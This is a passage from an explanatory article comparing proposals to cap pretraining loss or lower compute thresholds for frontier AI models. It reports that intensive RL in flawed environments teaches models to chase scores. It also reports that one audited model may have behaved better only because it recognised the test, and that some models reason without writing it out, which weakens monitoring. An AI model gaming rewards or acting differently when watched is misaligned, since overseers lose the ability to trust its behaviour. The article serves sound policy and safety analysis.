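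nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale RL on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit Anthropic's to AI agents that help with research. The forecasts differ, since a switch to RL happens once, while help from AI might keep growing. RL's own growth is also likely to slow now that its compute is no longer small. A useful forecast therefore needs separate estimates for pretraining and RL, and some view of which recent gains a developer can repeat.

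Training FLOPs have become a weaker guide to ability too. Kaplan argues that loss now tracks ability far better than total training compute does, because better algorithms have driven so much of recent progress. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOPs in any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. A company's total compute may therefore remain useful for forecasting even where the size of a single run is not.

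### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a proposal that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before RL, so a limit could take effect before the model learns to act on its own. Pachocki concedes that loss is hard to compare across companies and provides little information about specific dangers, and that the limits wouldn't cover progress outside pretraining.

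Kaplan thinks the last of these problems makes loss a poor basis for a limit. A limit set at a loss of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

He also worries that developers could manipulate their loss. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or add other training objectives, and get a worse loss without making the final product worse. This would barely hurt its business because customers don't pay for low loss. It would have to sell a weaker model or lie to look worse on a capability index.

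His most contested argument is that a cap could make AI more dangerous. Developers would have a reason to apply very intensive RL to smaller base models, or even to move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and intensive training in a flawed one can teach a model to chase scores habitually. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to broken environments.

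As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Anthropic released scores from an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same round of post-training. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better only for the audit. The comparison doesn't include the case he is worried about, a small base model with much more RL than usual.

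Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. He still thinks it is riskier to cap pretraining and leave RL unlimited.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) view the proposal more favourably in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They agree that loss is easy to manipulate. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could be very capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because −ln(0) is infinite. They would want auditors who can read the training code and try to bring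 out hidden abilities. They are less worried about comparisons between companies, since an outside body could build a shared test set.

Their larger concern is that researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods that the cap prevents them from using, and a company that later breaks or escapes the cap could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too. They also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

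Larsen and colleagues therefore consider the proposal incomplete, but still better than nothing. They disagree with Kaplan mainly about how far RL can improve a capped base model. OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 favours Kaplan, because capabilities rose quickly with almost no change in loss. But RL compute grew from a very low level in those years, and developers can't repeat that growth. A cap in 2027 would probably slow progress more than one in 2024 would have.

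The two companies' positions also overlap. Pachocki's limits would include "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and wants to add capability indices for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access to unreleased models.

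### Lower compute thresholds

Existing rules mostly rely on FLOPs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs to define frontier models, whose developers have legal safety duties. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Most of its models from this year fall below the current threshold.

Unlike a limit on loss, a FLOP threshold can count RL as well as pretraining, and developers and regulators can estimate FLOPs before a run begins. But as methods improve, a fixed threshold allows more capable models. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^25 FLOPs can match a run of 3 × 10^25 from one year earlier, or one of about 10^26 from two years earlier. Legislators could offset about two years of such progress by lowering the threshold tenfold, but they would have to lower it again as methods kept improving.

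Even the lower threshold would miss some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs to pretrain, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took 6.3 × 10^24. Judging by Magic's comparison with GPT-3, its $4 million model took about 1.6 × 10^24, less than a fifth of Anthropic's proposed threshold. A developer with poor methods could cross 10^25 with a much weaker model and have the same duties.
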